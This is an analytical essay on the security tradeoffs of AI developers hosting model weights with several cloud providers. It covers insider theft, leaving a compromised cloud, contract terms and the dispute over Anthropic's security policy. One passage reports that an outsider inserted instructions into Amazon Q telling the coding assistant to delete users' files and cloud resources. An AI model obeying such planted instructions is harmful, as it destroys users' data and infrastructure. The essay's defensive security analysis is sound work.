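Given this arithmetic, differences between providers matter more than their number, and these differences seem to be large among "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published in August, presents the latest security findings from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests and ranks neoclouds. The team spent four months testing 32 clusters at 25 providers. OneKey's *SemiAnalysis’ Neocloud Security Report Is a Warning for Crypto Infrastructure* (2026) lists unpatched software, exposed management networks and single access keys with sweeping permissions among the dangers.

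One case involved vCluster, a company whose software gives each customer of a cloud what looks like a separate system. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), vCluster acknowledged that a provider in SemiAnalysis's tests had set up the software so that customers shared machines, and said this went against its instructions. Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* describes such failures as widespread. Both companies sell products for isolating customers and are commenting on the same tests, so their agreement adds little to what SemiAnalysis found.

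The neoclouds also vary widely in quality. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reported on an earlier edition of the ranking, in which CoreWeave came first and Lambda was in the same tier as Amazon. The worst performers lacked even SOC 2 or ISO 27001, two common certifications that a company follows basic security practices. The ranking shows that a provider's size is a poor guide to its quality, but it measured much more than security, so it doesn't show that CoreWeave guards its machines better than Amazon does.

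How much this matters to OpenAI and Anthropic depends on what they rent. A site that serves only one developer, such as the data centres Fluidstack is building for Anthropic, has no other customers who could break into that developer's work. Large customers can also demand stricter terms than a tester renting an ordinary cluster would get. But an exposed management network is dangerous at any site, because it can give an intruder control of the machines at a level below the developer's software.

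Commercial pressure works against careful checking. *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, theCUBE's interview about the neoclouds, describes rapid delivery of capacity as something they cannot compromise on, and demand from OpenAI and Anthropic as a force behind GPU purchases. Anthropic signed with Volta when it was a week old and had no security record to examine. If providers vary this much, the example of a 10 per cent provider joining a 1 per cent one is a better guide than the table of identical providers.

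### Models and data reached through other companies

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 companies because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that a handful of people in a private Discord group were using it from the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this person's access with a guess about the model's location, based on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies with training.

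Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reported no evidence that the group had affected Anthropic's core systems.

The group used the model without permission but is not known to have copied its weights, which would be much more serious because Anthropic can still cut off a user's access. The reports also did not identify the vendor as a cloud provider. But the case does show how two outside companies can together create an opening, since the group used one firm's access and information leaked from another. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak became more likely with every company Anthropic added,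 and that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also asserted that China must have breached the model already, inferring this from how easily the Discord group got in.

Customer data has also leaked through a supplier. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken names, email addresses and other details of some of its business users from Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on one of OpenAI's websites. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel but couldn't get the data back.

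Outsiders have also leaked actual model weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee at one of its early customers had leaked a model. Meta and Mistral had far less control over these recipients than a developer normally has over a cloud provider, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often a provider would lose a copy. They do show that a developer's own defences offer no protection once a careless or disloyal outsider holds the file.

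The public record is also probably incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

### Know-how that leaks without a file

A rival can also gain from learning how a developer builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, examines how to protect this know-how, meaning the techniques and design choices that make AI systems better. Unlike weights, which sit in one file, it is spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories. An outsider can pick some of it up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, which a limit on how fast data can leave a building does not prevent.

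Each new provider creates more occasions for this kind of leak. To make a model run well on an unfamiliar chip, the developer's engineers may need help from the chip's designers, who may then learn something about the model's structure. Anthropic, which uses three families of chips and plans to add a fourth from AMD, has to manage such conversations with several companies, some of which build competing models.

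The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means limiting where a complete idea is available and who needs to know it. Using several providers can suit this approach, because a company that only serves finished models to customers does not need to learn how the developer trained them.

### Copies inside a single provider

Supporters of using several providers can reply that a developer with one provider already has many copies of its model's weights. A large cloud company runs data centres in many places, and a popular model runs on thousands of chips at once. Amazon's Project Rainier, which Anthropic uses, is spread over three states. If the weights can be stolen from every location that holds them, moving half of the copies to another company doesn't increase the number of locations.

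This reply is partly right, but how far it holds depends on where the risk comes from. Some risks are specific to a site, such as a burglar, a bribed guard or a badly locked cage. Others come from the company, whose administrators, login systems and management software reach all its sites. Suppose the weights are stored at ten sites, each site has a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of theft, and each company involved adds 1 per cent. The yearly chance of a theft is then about 3 per cent if one company runs all ten sites, and about 6.8 per cent if five companies run two each.

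If the two figures are reversed, so that each site carries a 1 per cent risk and each company only 0.2 per cent, the chance is 9.7 per cent with one company and 10.5 per cent with five. The developer would then gain more from reducing the number of sites than of companies. These figures are also illustrative, but the company plausibly matters more when the attacker is a hacker working from abroad, and the site when the attacker has people nearby.

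RAND's advice to limit the number of systems and the SL5 draft's rules for each facility apply even to a developer with one provider. Using one provider doesn't by itself mean having few copies. But such a developer has fewer outside administrators, and only one provider's login and management systems to check.

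## Whether a developer can leave a compromised provider

Supporters of using several providers rely on the developer being able to move its work and model weights off a compromised cloud and end that cloud's access to them. This protects only what the attackers have not yet taken, such as the developer's next models and its customers' future conversations.

This protection can still be valuable when developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Thieves who lost access in October would have missed Fable 5.2. But a stolen model that can find security flaws doesn't become less dangerous when its developer releases a better one.

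Each step in leaving a compromised provider can fail. The developer has to learn of the compromise, revoke credentials and encryption keys, stop sending new weights, and confirm that the provider has deleted the old ones. The developer also has to move its training and serving to other machines, along with any customers who buy its models through that provider.

### Learning of the compromise

A developer can monitor its own programs, but the provider keeps the records of who entered the building, who logged in to the host machines and which administrator read a disk. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into US officials' email, which showed how much a customer depends on such records. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key from Microsoft, which ran the email service. They used the key to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. From May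 2023 they read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June, about a month after it began. The department paid Microsoft for premium logs that recorded each time someone opened a mailbox item, and its analysts had written a rule to flag unusual patterns in them. The FBI and CISA said they knew of no other logs that would have revealed the activity. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have these logs and depended on Microsoft to tell them about an intrusion. Microsoft agreed that July to give more customers the logs at no extra charge.

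Even after the discovery, customers could not tell whether Microsoft had fully fixed the vulnerability. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, blamed the breach partly on Microsoft's security culture and reported that the company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

An AI developer is a bigger customer than any of these victims and can demand better logs. It can also plant decoys, such as a password that no employee has reason to use, and treat any attempt to use it as a sign of an intruder. But decoys reveal only intruders who use them, and a provider insider with enough access could alter the logs. A developer may therefore learn of a theft only when the provider, a government agency or the thief reveals it.

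### Cutting off access

Once the developer knows about the compromise, it replaces every password, token and key that the attackers might hold. It is easy to miss a few. In October 2023 hackers broke into Okta, which manages employee logins for other companies, and took credentials belonging to its customer Cloudflare. Cloudflare replaced its credentials but missed four out of thousands because it wrongly believed that nobody used them. In November attackers used those four to enter Cloudflare's internal systems and view some of its source code. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials.

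Replacing keys can also interrupt service, which gives companies a reason to put it off. The key that Storm-0558 obtained dated from 2016. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a large outage.

If the developer destroys the key to its stored weights, nobody can read the encrypted file. But the chips running the model hold decrypted weights in memory until the developer stops the program or someone cuts the power. An attacker who controls the host machine may be able to copy the weights before then. If the developer keeps its keys in the provider's key service, it has to rely on the compromised provider to disable them.

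The developer can immediately stop sending new weights to the compromised provider, unless its software automatically copies each new version to every cloud. But if it is training a model on that provider's machines, the newest weights are already there, and it has to stop the run and resume elsewhere from a saved copy, after checking that nobody has tampered with the copy.

### Confirming deletion

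A developer can tell the provider's system to delete a file but usually can't check that every copy is gone. Cloud providers store data in several places so that a failed disk doesn't destroy it, and they may also keep backups. As calculated in the previous section, a forgotten copy at a weak provider can leave the developer at greater risk than before the move.

NIST's guidelines on erasing storage include destroying the encryption key, which makes all the encrypted copies useless at once. This method fails if someone has copied the key or saved an unencrypted version of the weights. A provider can sign a certificate of destruction, but its staff may not know about a copy that an intruder made. At a dedicated site, the developer can send its own people to watch the drives being shredded.

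### Running the model on other chips

At 10 gigabits per second, a developer can send the weights of a two-terabyte model to another provider in about 27 minutes, but making the model run well on different chips takes much longer.

Engineers write a model in a general programming framework, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular chip. They then rewrite by hand the few operations that take up most of the running time. They also have to divide the model among chips differently, because chips vary in memory and in how they connect to one another. Finally, they test whether the model's answers are still as good.

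Nvidia has been adding to CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, since 2006, and alternatives have had less time to mature. Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment* reports that Amazon lent Anthropic one of its first Trainium chips to try over a weekend, and that an Anthropic employee found a flaw in the chip's compiler before the weekend was over.

Anthropic's September 2025 report on three faults that made Claude's answers worse shows how hard these problems are to find, even for a company with years of experience on several chips. One fault was in Google's compiler for TPUs. A language model chooses each word by calculating a probability for every candidate. The compiler ran parts of this calculation at different levels of numerical precision, so two operations sometimes gave different results for the most likely word, and the program dropped it. Anthropic had used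 a workaround for a related problem since December 2024, and removing it in August 2025 exposed the deeper fault. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

In another fault, from 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change later that month made the problem worse, and in the worst hour 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic's usual tests missed these faults, and it was still rolling out fixes in mid-September. Engineers moving a model in an emergency would have much less time to find such errors.

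A developer that runs its newest model on several kinds of chip has already done most of this work. Anthropic does this, but it still told investors that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

OpenAI would probably find it easier to move between providers that all rent out Nvidia GPUs, because its models would need fewer changes, but the new provider could have the same flaw in Nvidia's software as the old one. To move easily and also protect itself against shared flaws, a developer has to keep its models ready to run on more than one kind of chip at all times, which takes up engineers' time and computing capacity.

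### Finding room for the work

The other providers also need enough free chips. Suppose three providers supply 50, 30 and 20 units of computing capacity, and the developer's work requires 90. The developer has 10 units to spare, which is not enough to replace even the smallest provider.

| Supplier the developer leaves | Units remaining | Share of demand it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| The one with 20 units | 80 | 89% |
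| The one with 30 units | 70 | 78% |
| The one with 50 units | 50 | 56% |

*Illustrative figures.*

A developer can leave any one supplier without cutting back only if the others can cover all its demand. With *n* equal suppliers, each must be able to provide 1/(*n* − 1) of demand. If demand is 90 units, two suppliers would need a total capacity of 180 units, three would need 135, and five would need 112.5. Adding suppliers therefore makes it cheaper to be ready to leave one, but each also adds to the risk of theft.

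Anthropic has not had that kind of reserve, because customer demand has kept exceeding its capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year ones. It said this spending was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic could therefore find some capacity at short notice, but a developer leaving a large provider would need far more. Anthropic also warned that its remaining infrastructure might not make up for the loss of a large facility, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

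Customers might not bear the whole shortfall, because developers use most of their capacity for other things. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. If the developer in the example divides its capacity the same way, it needs about 24 of its 90 units for customers. Dropping its largest supplier would leave it with 50 units, about twice what customers need, but it would have to cut training, research and internal use by about 60 per cent. Anthropic already switches some chips between serving and training during the day, so a developer could plausibly make this kind of shift if its remaining chips can run the models. A company racing its competitors would still be reluctant to give up that much research because of an unconfirmed suspicion.

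### Moving customers who buy through the cloud

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills these customers, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, according to Hindustan Times. To leave one of the three, Anthropic would have to persuade that cloud's customers to open accounts with Anthropic directly or with a different cloud.

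Some customers could switch in a day. Others would need to change software that logs in through the cloud's own system, or find more money because they have committed their budget to that cloud. A bank or hospital might have to repeat its security review. Until these customers move, Anthropic must either keep a model available on the compromised cloud or cut off their access.

A developer could keep using a compromised provider to serve a model that the attackers have already stolen, since this would not expose the weights any further. But customers' conversations would remain exposed, and attackers who control the machines might tamper with the model's answers.

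### What Anthropic would still owe

A developer that leaves a cloud provider can still owe it money. Most of Anthropic's large agreements are take-or-pay commitments, which require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. The table gives the terms from its October 2026 prospectus, as Tom's Hardware reported them.

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | When Anthropic can end it early |
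|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five years from each lease's start | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only for Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only for Amazon's uncured material breach |
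| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | For Microsoft's uncured material breach, or for capacity it does not deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | For missed delivery or availability targets, or an uncured material breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | For missed delivery dates or an uncured material breach; $34.9 billion also depended on Lambda securing a building in time |
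| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed sum | Not stated; first capacity in 2027 | Only for AMD's uncured material breach |

These sums have been rising. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a September draft in which the minimum for Microsoft was $31.4 billion and the maximum for SpaceX was $84.5 billion. The Google commitment reached about $121.3 billion in an amendment of 2 November, according to Rijo. That amendment put all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of this, or 24 per cent, was for agreements that a party could terminate or that depended on conditions not yet met, according to the investment firm AdValorem's summary, *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed sums, according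 to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

Leaving Amazon early could be expensive for Anthropic. If it spends less than the minimum in their agreement, it must pay the difference, Mint reported. The $110 billion minimum averages about $11 billion a year. If Anthropic spent at that rate for two years and then left without grounds for cancelling, it would still owe $88 billion and would also have to pay for replacement chips. By 10 November, it already had $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer; its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion.

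SpaceX is much easier to leave. Its prospectus, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in May, described an agreement with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month that either company could end on 90 days' notice. By October the agreements had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so the notice period would cost Anthropic about $9 billion. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to find other chips.

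None of these terms, as reported, requires Anthropic to keep its weights on a provider's machines, so it can withdraw them at once and continue paying. It could still use the machines for work that doesn't involve the weights, such as preparing public text for training, though it would struggle to find $11 billion of such work a year.

Less is public about OpenAI's terms. In October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and in November it committed to spend $38 billion with Amazon over seven years. Neither announcement gave cancellation terms. OpenAI's three 2025 agreements with CoreWeave were worth up to $22.4 billion, and CoreWeave said in its prospectus that its committed contracts were generally take-or-pay. OpenAI therefore probably faces similar costs, but the public terms don't show whether it negotiated a right to leave after a security failure.

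### Whether a break-in counts as a material breach

A material breach is a failure serious enough to defeat much of the purpose of a contract. American courts commonly consider how much of the expected benefit the injured side has lost, whether money can make up for the loss, and how likely the other side is to fix the failure. A developer whose weights were stolen would have lost much of the expected benefit, but it would also have to show that the provider broke a promise in the contract.

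Cloud companies rarely guarantee that nobody will break in. Amazon's standard customer agreement commits it to "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content. If a foreign intelligence agency broke in despite such measures, the provider could argue that it had met this commitment, but its defence would be weaker if it had ignored a known flaw for months. Anthropic's negotiated contracts may set stricter standards than the public agreement, but the reported terms don't show whether they do.

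The word "uncured" is also a difficulty, because Amazon's standard agreement gives the side at fault 30 days after notice to fix a breach. A provider could repair the flaw in that time and claim it had cured the breach, while the developer could argue that the repair did not undo the theft of its weights. The outcome would depend on the contract's wording and the court, and much of the evidence would be in the provider's logs.

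The early-exit rights that the press has reported for Anthropic cover late delivery, poor availability, default and material breach in general, but none is specific to security failures. If the full contracts have no such clause either, Anthropic would have to decide whether to leave a compromised provider long before it knew whether it could stop paying.

### How banks prepare to leave

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem, because many banks now depend on a few cloud companies. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. Banks must identify alternatives, plan how to transfer their data securely, and test and review these plans.

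DORA also requires a bank's contract to let it terminate if the provider has "evidenced weaknesses" in managing technology risk, including in how it keeps data confidential. The bank can do so without waiting for a theft or proving that the weakness caused one. A developer could ask for the same clause.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to plan for both an orderly exit from a provider and a "stressed exit", which follows a sudden event such as the provider's failure or insolvency. Banks can choose how to exit, such as by moving the service in-house or to another provider, as long as important services continue.

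These rules bind banks rather than AI developers and focus on keeping services running. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period during which the old provider keeps serving the bank. This helps when a provider is going out of business, but a developer leaving a provider compromised by spies needs to remove its newest weights immediately and may want the transition period only for less sensitive work. A bank can also usually find another cloud with enough ordinary servers, while a frontier developer may need hundreds of thousands of scarce AI chips.

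### What developers have left so far

OpenAI dropped its analytics supplier Mixpanel over security after a breach at the firm exposed details of some of OpenAI's business users. The attacker took the data on 9 November 2025. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating but did not hand over the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI had removed Mixpanel from its live services by the time it informed the public on 26 November, when it also said it would review the security of its other suppliers.

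Mixpanel was easy for OpenAI to leave because it only measured how people used a website. OpenAI didn't have to find new chips or move any customers, and ChatGPT worked without Mixpanel. But OpenAI depended on Mixpanel to learn what had happened, and the attacker had held the data for 16 days before OpenAI saw what was in it.

No frontier developer has publicly said that it left a cloud provider over security. When OpenAI stopped using only Microsoft, it gained capacity and kept Microsoft as a supplier. The lack of a public case doesn't prove that developers can't leave, since they may never have found a compromise serious enough to justify leaving. They may also have withdrawn their most sensitive models from a provider without announcing it, while still paying for its capacity and using it for other work.

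## Whose insiders and security culture decide the outcome

Supporters of using several cloud providers also claim that the safety of a developer's models then doesn't depend on any single vendor's employees or security habits. Whether this is true depends on how many providers an attacker has to get past. An attacker has to reach every company that runs a model to shut it down everywhere, but needs only one disloyal employee at any company that holds a full copy of the weights to steal them.

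### What one disloyal employee can do

The table compares a developer with one cloud provider to a developer with five. Each provider holds a full copy of the weights, and in both cases the insider works for one provider.

| What the insider wants | With one provider | With five equal providers |
|---|---|---|
| To steal the weights | One company's staff are in a position to try | Five companies' staff are in a position to try, and one success is enough |
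| To stop the service | Can stop all of it | Can stop about a fifth of it |
| To tamper with a model that is serving customers | Can affect every customer | Can affect the customers whose requests go to that provider |
| To tamper with a model during training | Can affect every customer | Can still affect every customer, because the developer copies the finished model to all five |

Using several providers therefore limits tampering with a model already in service, but not tampering during training, which often takes place at one provider.

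Before sending out the weights file, the developer can compute a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and then check every copy against that hash. This works just as well with one provider as with five. A second provider helps if the insider alters the program that runs the model rather than the weights file, because the developer can send the same questions to both clouds and compare the answers. But answers from different kinds of chip normally differ a little, so a subtle change could go unnoticed.

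A second provider can help a customer recover from a mistake by one vendor's staff. In May 2024 Google's cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members, because a Google employee had left a field blank in an internal tool a year earlier. UniSuper kept duplicates in two Google locations, and the deletion removed both. Members could not get into their accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered partly because it had backups with another company, although Google later said backups in its own storage had survived too.

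A developer's own employees can often reach every provider it uses. In September 2018, five months after leaving the technology company Cisco, an engineer named Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh got into Cisco's systems on Amazon's cloud and deleted 456 virtual machines. More than 16,000 customer accounts stopped working, some for two weeks. He launched the attack from an account on Google's cloud, and a court later sentenced him to two years in prison. Someone with similar access at an AI developer that uses five clouds could delete virtual machines on all of them in one afternoon.

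### Microsoft's record since 2023

A provider's security culture shows in what its engineers do when a precaution would delay a product or interrupt a service. For example, Microsoft decided in 2021 to stop replacing old signing keys, and hackers used one of those keys in the 2023 breach of US officials' email.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's April 2024 report on that breach concluded that it was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Other large cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. In 2021 Microsoft had also let a laptop from a newly acquired company join its network without noticing that hackers had compromised it. Microsoft left an explanation of the theft on its website for months after it knew it had no evidence for that explanation. The Board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider postponing new features until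 security had improved substantially.

Microsoft accepted responsibility for every failing in the report. It expanded a reform programme it had started in November 2023, tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and made security part of every employee's performance review. In September 2024 it reported that it now creates, stores and automatically replaces its signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, which directly addresses the weakness behind the breach. Most of the evidence for these reforms comes from Microsoft itself.

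In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers had no direct access, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances, who entered the commands for them. Many escorts knew far less about the systems than the engineers did and could not tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work, and the Defense Department ordered an outside audit in August. The draft SL5 standard also relies on escorts for visiting technicians, and an escort who can't follow what the technician is doing is of little use.

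In September 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema described a flaw in Entra ID, the service that manages logins for Microsoft's cloud customers. Microsoft's own programs used undocumented tokens to act on behalf of users, and an old interface failed to check which customer a token came from. An attacker could have obtained a token in a test account and used it to pose as an administrator at any other customer. The victim's logs would not have shown the attacker reading its data. An AI developer on Microsoft's cloud could have lost control of its machines there, however careful its own staff were.

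To its credit, Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of hearing from Mollema in July, and it found no sign that anyone had exploited it. But more than a year after the Board's report, its systems had accepted a token they should have rejected, as they had in 2023.

### Amazon, Google and Oracle

In Amazon's best-known case, in 2019, Paige Thompson took data on about 106 million people that the bank Capital One stored on Amazon's cloud. Thompson had worked for Amazon until 2016, but she got in through the bank's badly configured firewall rather than through access left over from her job. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter that Amazon shared the blame because it had left in place a known weakness that Google and Microsoft guarded against. A month later, Amazon released a more secure version of the affected service.

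In July 2025 an outsider inserted instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. The code repository's settings gave the outsider too much access, and Amazon published the altered version without noticing. An error in the inserted text kept the instructions from working. This attack on integrity got through the normal release process of a company that also hosts Anthropic's models.

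Google rebuilt much of its internal security after Chinese hackers broke in and stole intellectual property in 2009. Its recent public failures have mostly come from careless changes, such as the blank field that erased UniSuper's systems. Google also admitted that the code behind its worldwide outage in June 2025 lacked proper error handling.

Oracle's main failing in 2025 was in what it told people about a hack. In March a hacker offered to sell about six million records, supposedly taken from Oracle's cloud login servers. Oracle denied that its cloud had been breached, but some customers told reporters that samples of the data were genuine. In April Oracle wrote to customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers, which it said had never been part of its main cloud service. Developers rely partly on such statements when deciding whether to leave a provider, so a narrowly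 worded denial can delay that decision by weeks.

These records don't support a reliable ranking of the providers. Microsoft looks worst partly because a government panel investigated it and published the results. Nobody has examined Amazon, Google or Oracle in the same way, and it may be a while before anyone does, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the panel's members in January 2025. The records do show that each of these companies has made serious mistakes, and that the mistakes differ.

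### Employees who took what they could reach

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by a cloud company's employee took place at Google, where Linwei Ding was a software engineer working on the systems that run the company's AI data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. He pasted the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. During this time he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and setting up another.

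Google did not notice the uploads as they happened. In December 2023 it questioned Ding about later ones, and he assured an investigator that he had deleted the files. Google searched his earlier network activity only after learning, by the end of that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google office to make him appear to be at work in the United States. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

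Ding took his employer's own secrets and is not known to have accessed any customer's model. The text documents he copied were also far smaller than a file of model weights, which would have been harder to move unnoticed. But his case shows that a company with one of the strongest reputations for security can fail to notice for most of a year that an employee is copying material central to its AI business. His conviction may deter others, though it came nearly three years after he finished copying.

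Less serious abuse is more common. According to an internal document obtained by Vice in 2021, Google dismissed 80 employees over security-related violations between 2018 and 2020. Most of the allegations in 2020 involved mishandling confidential information, and about a tenth involved misusing systems, including looking at user or employee data. Neither Google nor any other provider can count the people it failed to catch.

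Suppliers' employees have already misused access to Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The flaw lasted several weeks and exposed Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. This may be the same episode as the Discord group's use of Mythos that month. The contractors took no weights and did not work for cloud providers, but the developer again depended on an outsider to alert it.

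### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

In November 2025 people argued publicly over whether Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights from its own cloud providers. The dispute was about its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out a security standard called ASL-3. Anthropic had applied this standard to its most capable model in May 2025 as a precaution against people using the model to make biological or chemical weapons. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. The attackers it listed included criminal hackers, terrorist groups, Anthropic's own employees and "corporate espionage teams".

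*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to protect its model weights from corporate espionage teams. The policy made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Habryka reasoned that a developer's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, and Microsoft had announced that day that it would too, so he inferred that the weights were in many ordinary data centres. He argued that an executive at one of these companies could send in a corporate espionage team, alter the access logs and give the team nearly unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

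The policy excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to devise new kinds of attack. Habryka replied that a provider would not need a new kind of attack to open its own machines. He added, with less confidence, that Microsoft's data centres had a reputation for weaker security than Google's or Amazon's, so the new agreement might let in a wider range of attackers.

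Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. If the three were equally likely to try, each would account for about 2 percentage points, so a developer that used only one would face about a third of the risk. These are one person's guesses, and an attempt might fail.

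The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a company caught stealing from a customer would lose far more than it could gain, and that its executives could go to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose staff had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. He supposed that 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude raised its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and that the risk of getting caught was 10 per cent. The expected gain would then be 3 per cent of Microsoft's value, so the theft would pay only if getting caught cost less than 30 per cent of that value, before counting prison sentences or the loss of Anthropic as a customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, which gives them another reason not to steal from it.

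Hodak's argument applies to a decision by the company, but an employee who sells the weights or works for a foreign government doesn't bear the company's losses. Ding's case is closer to that of such an employee.

### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him that a 14 May 2025 change to the policy dealt with his concerns.

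That change widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, meaning anyone who had, or could request, access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the revision minor. It took effect eight days before the company announced that it was applying ASL-3.

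Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who works on the policy, said in the same discussion that the May change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He said "insider" could include people at partner companies, citing CISA's definition, which covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. His main worry about models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought security against opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that threat.

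Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. If each person were equally likely to steal the weights, the larger group would pose 20 to 60 times the risk. The real ratio is probably smaller, because a technician who can open a server still needs the skill to get the weights out of it.

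Karnofsky disputed the estimate. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought most people covered by the definition worked at Anthropic. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to the systems, which many more people have than access to the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights and did not know why the policy was worded differently.

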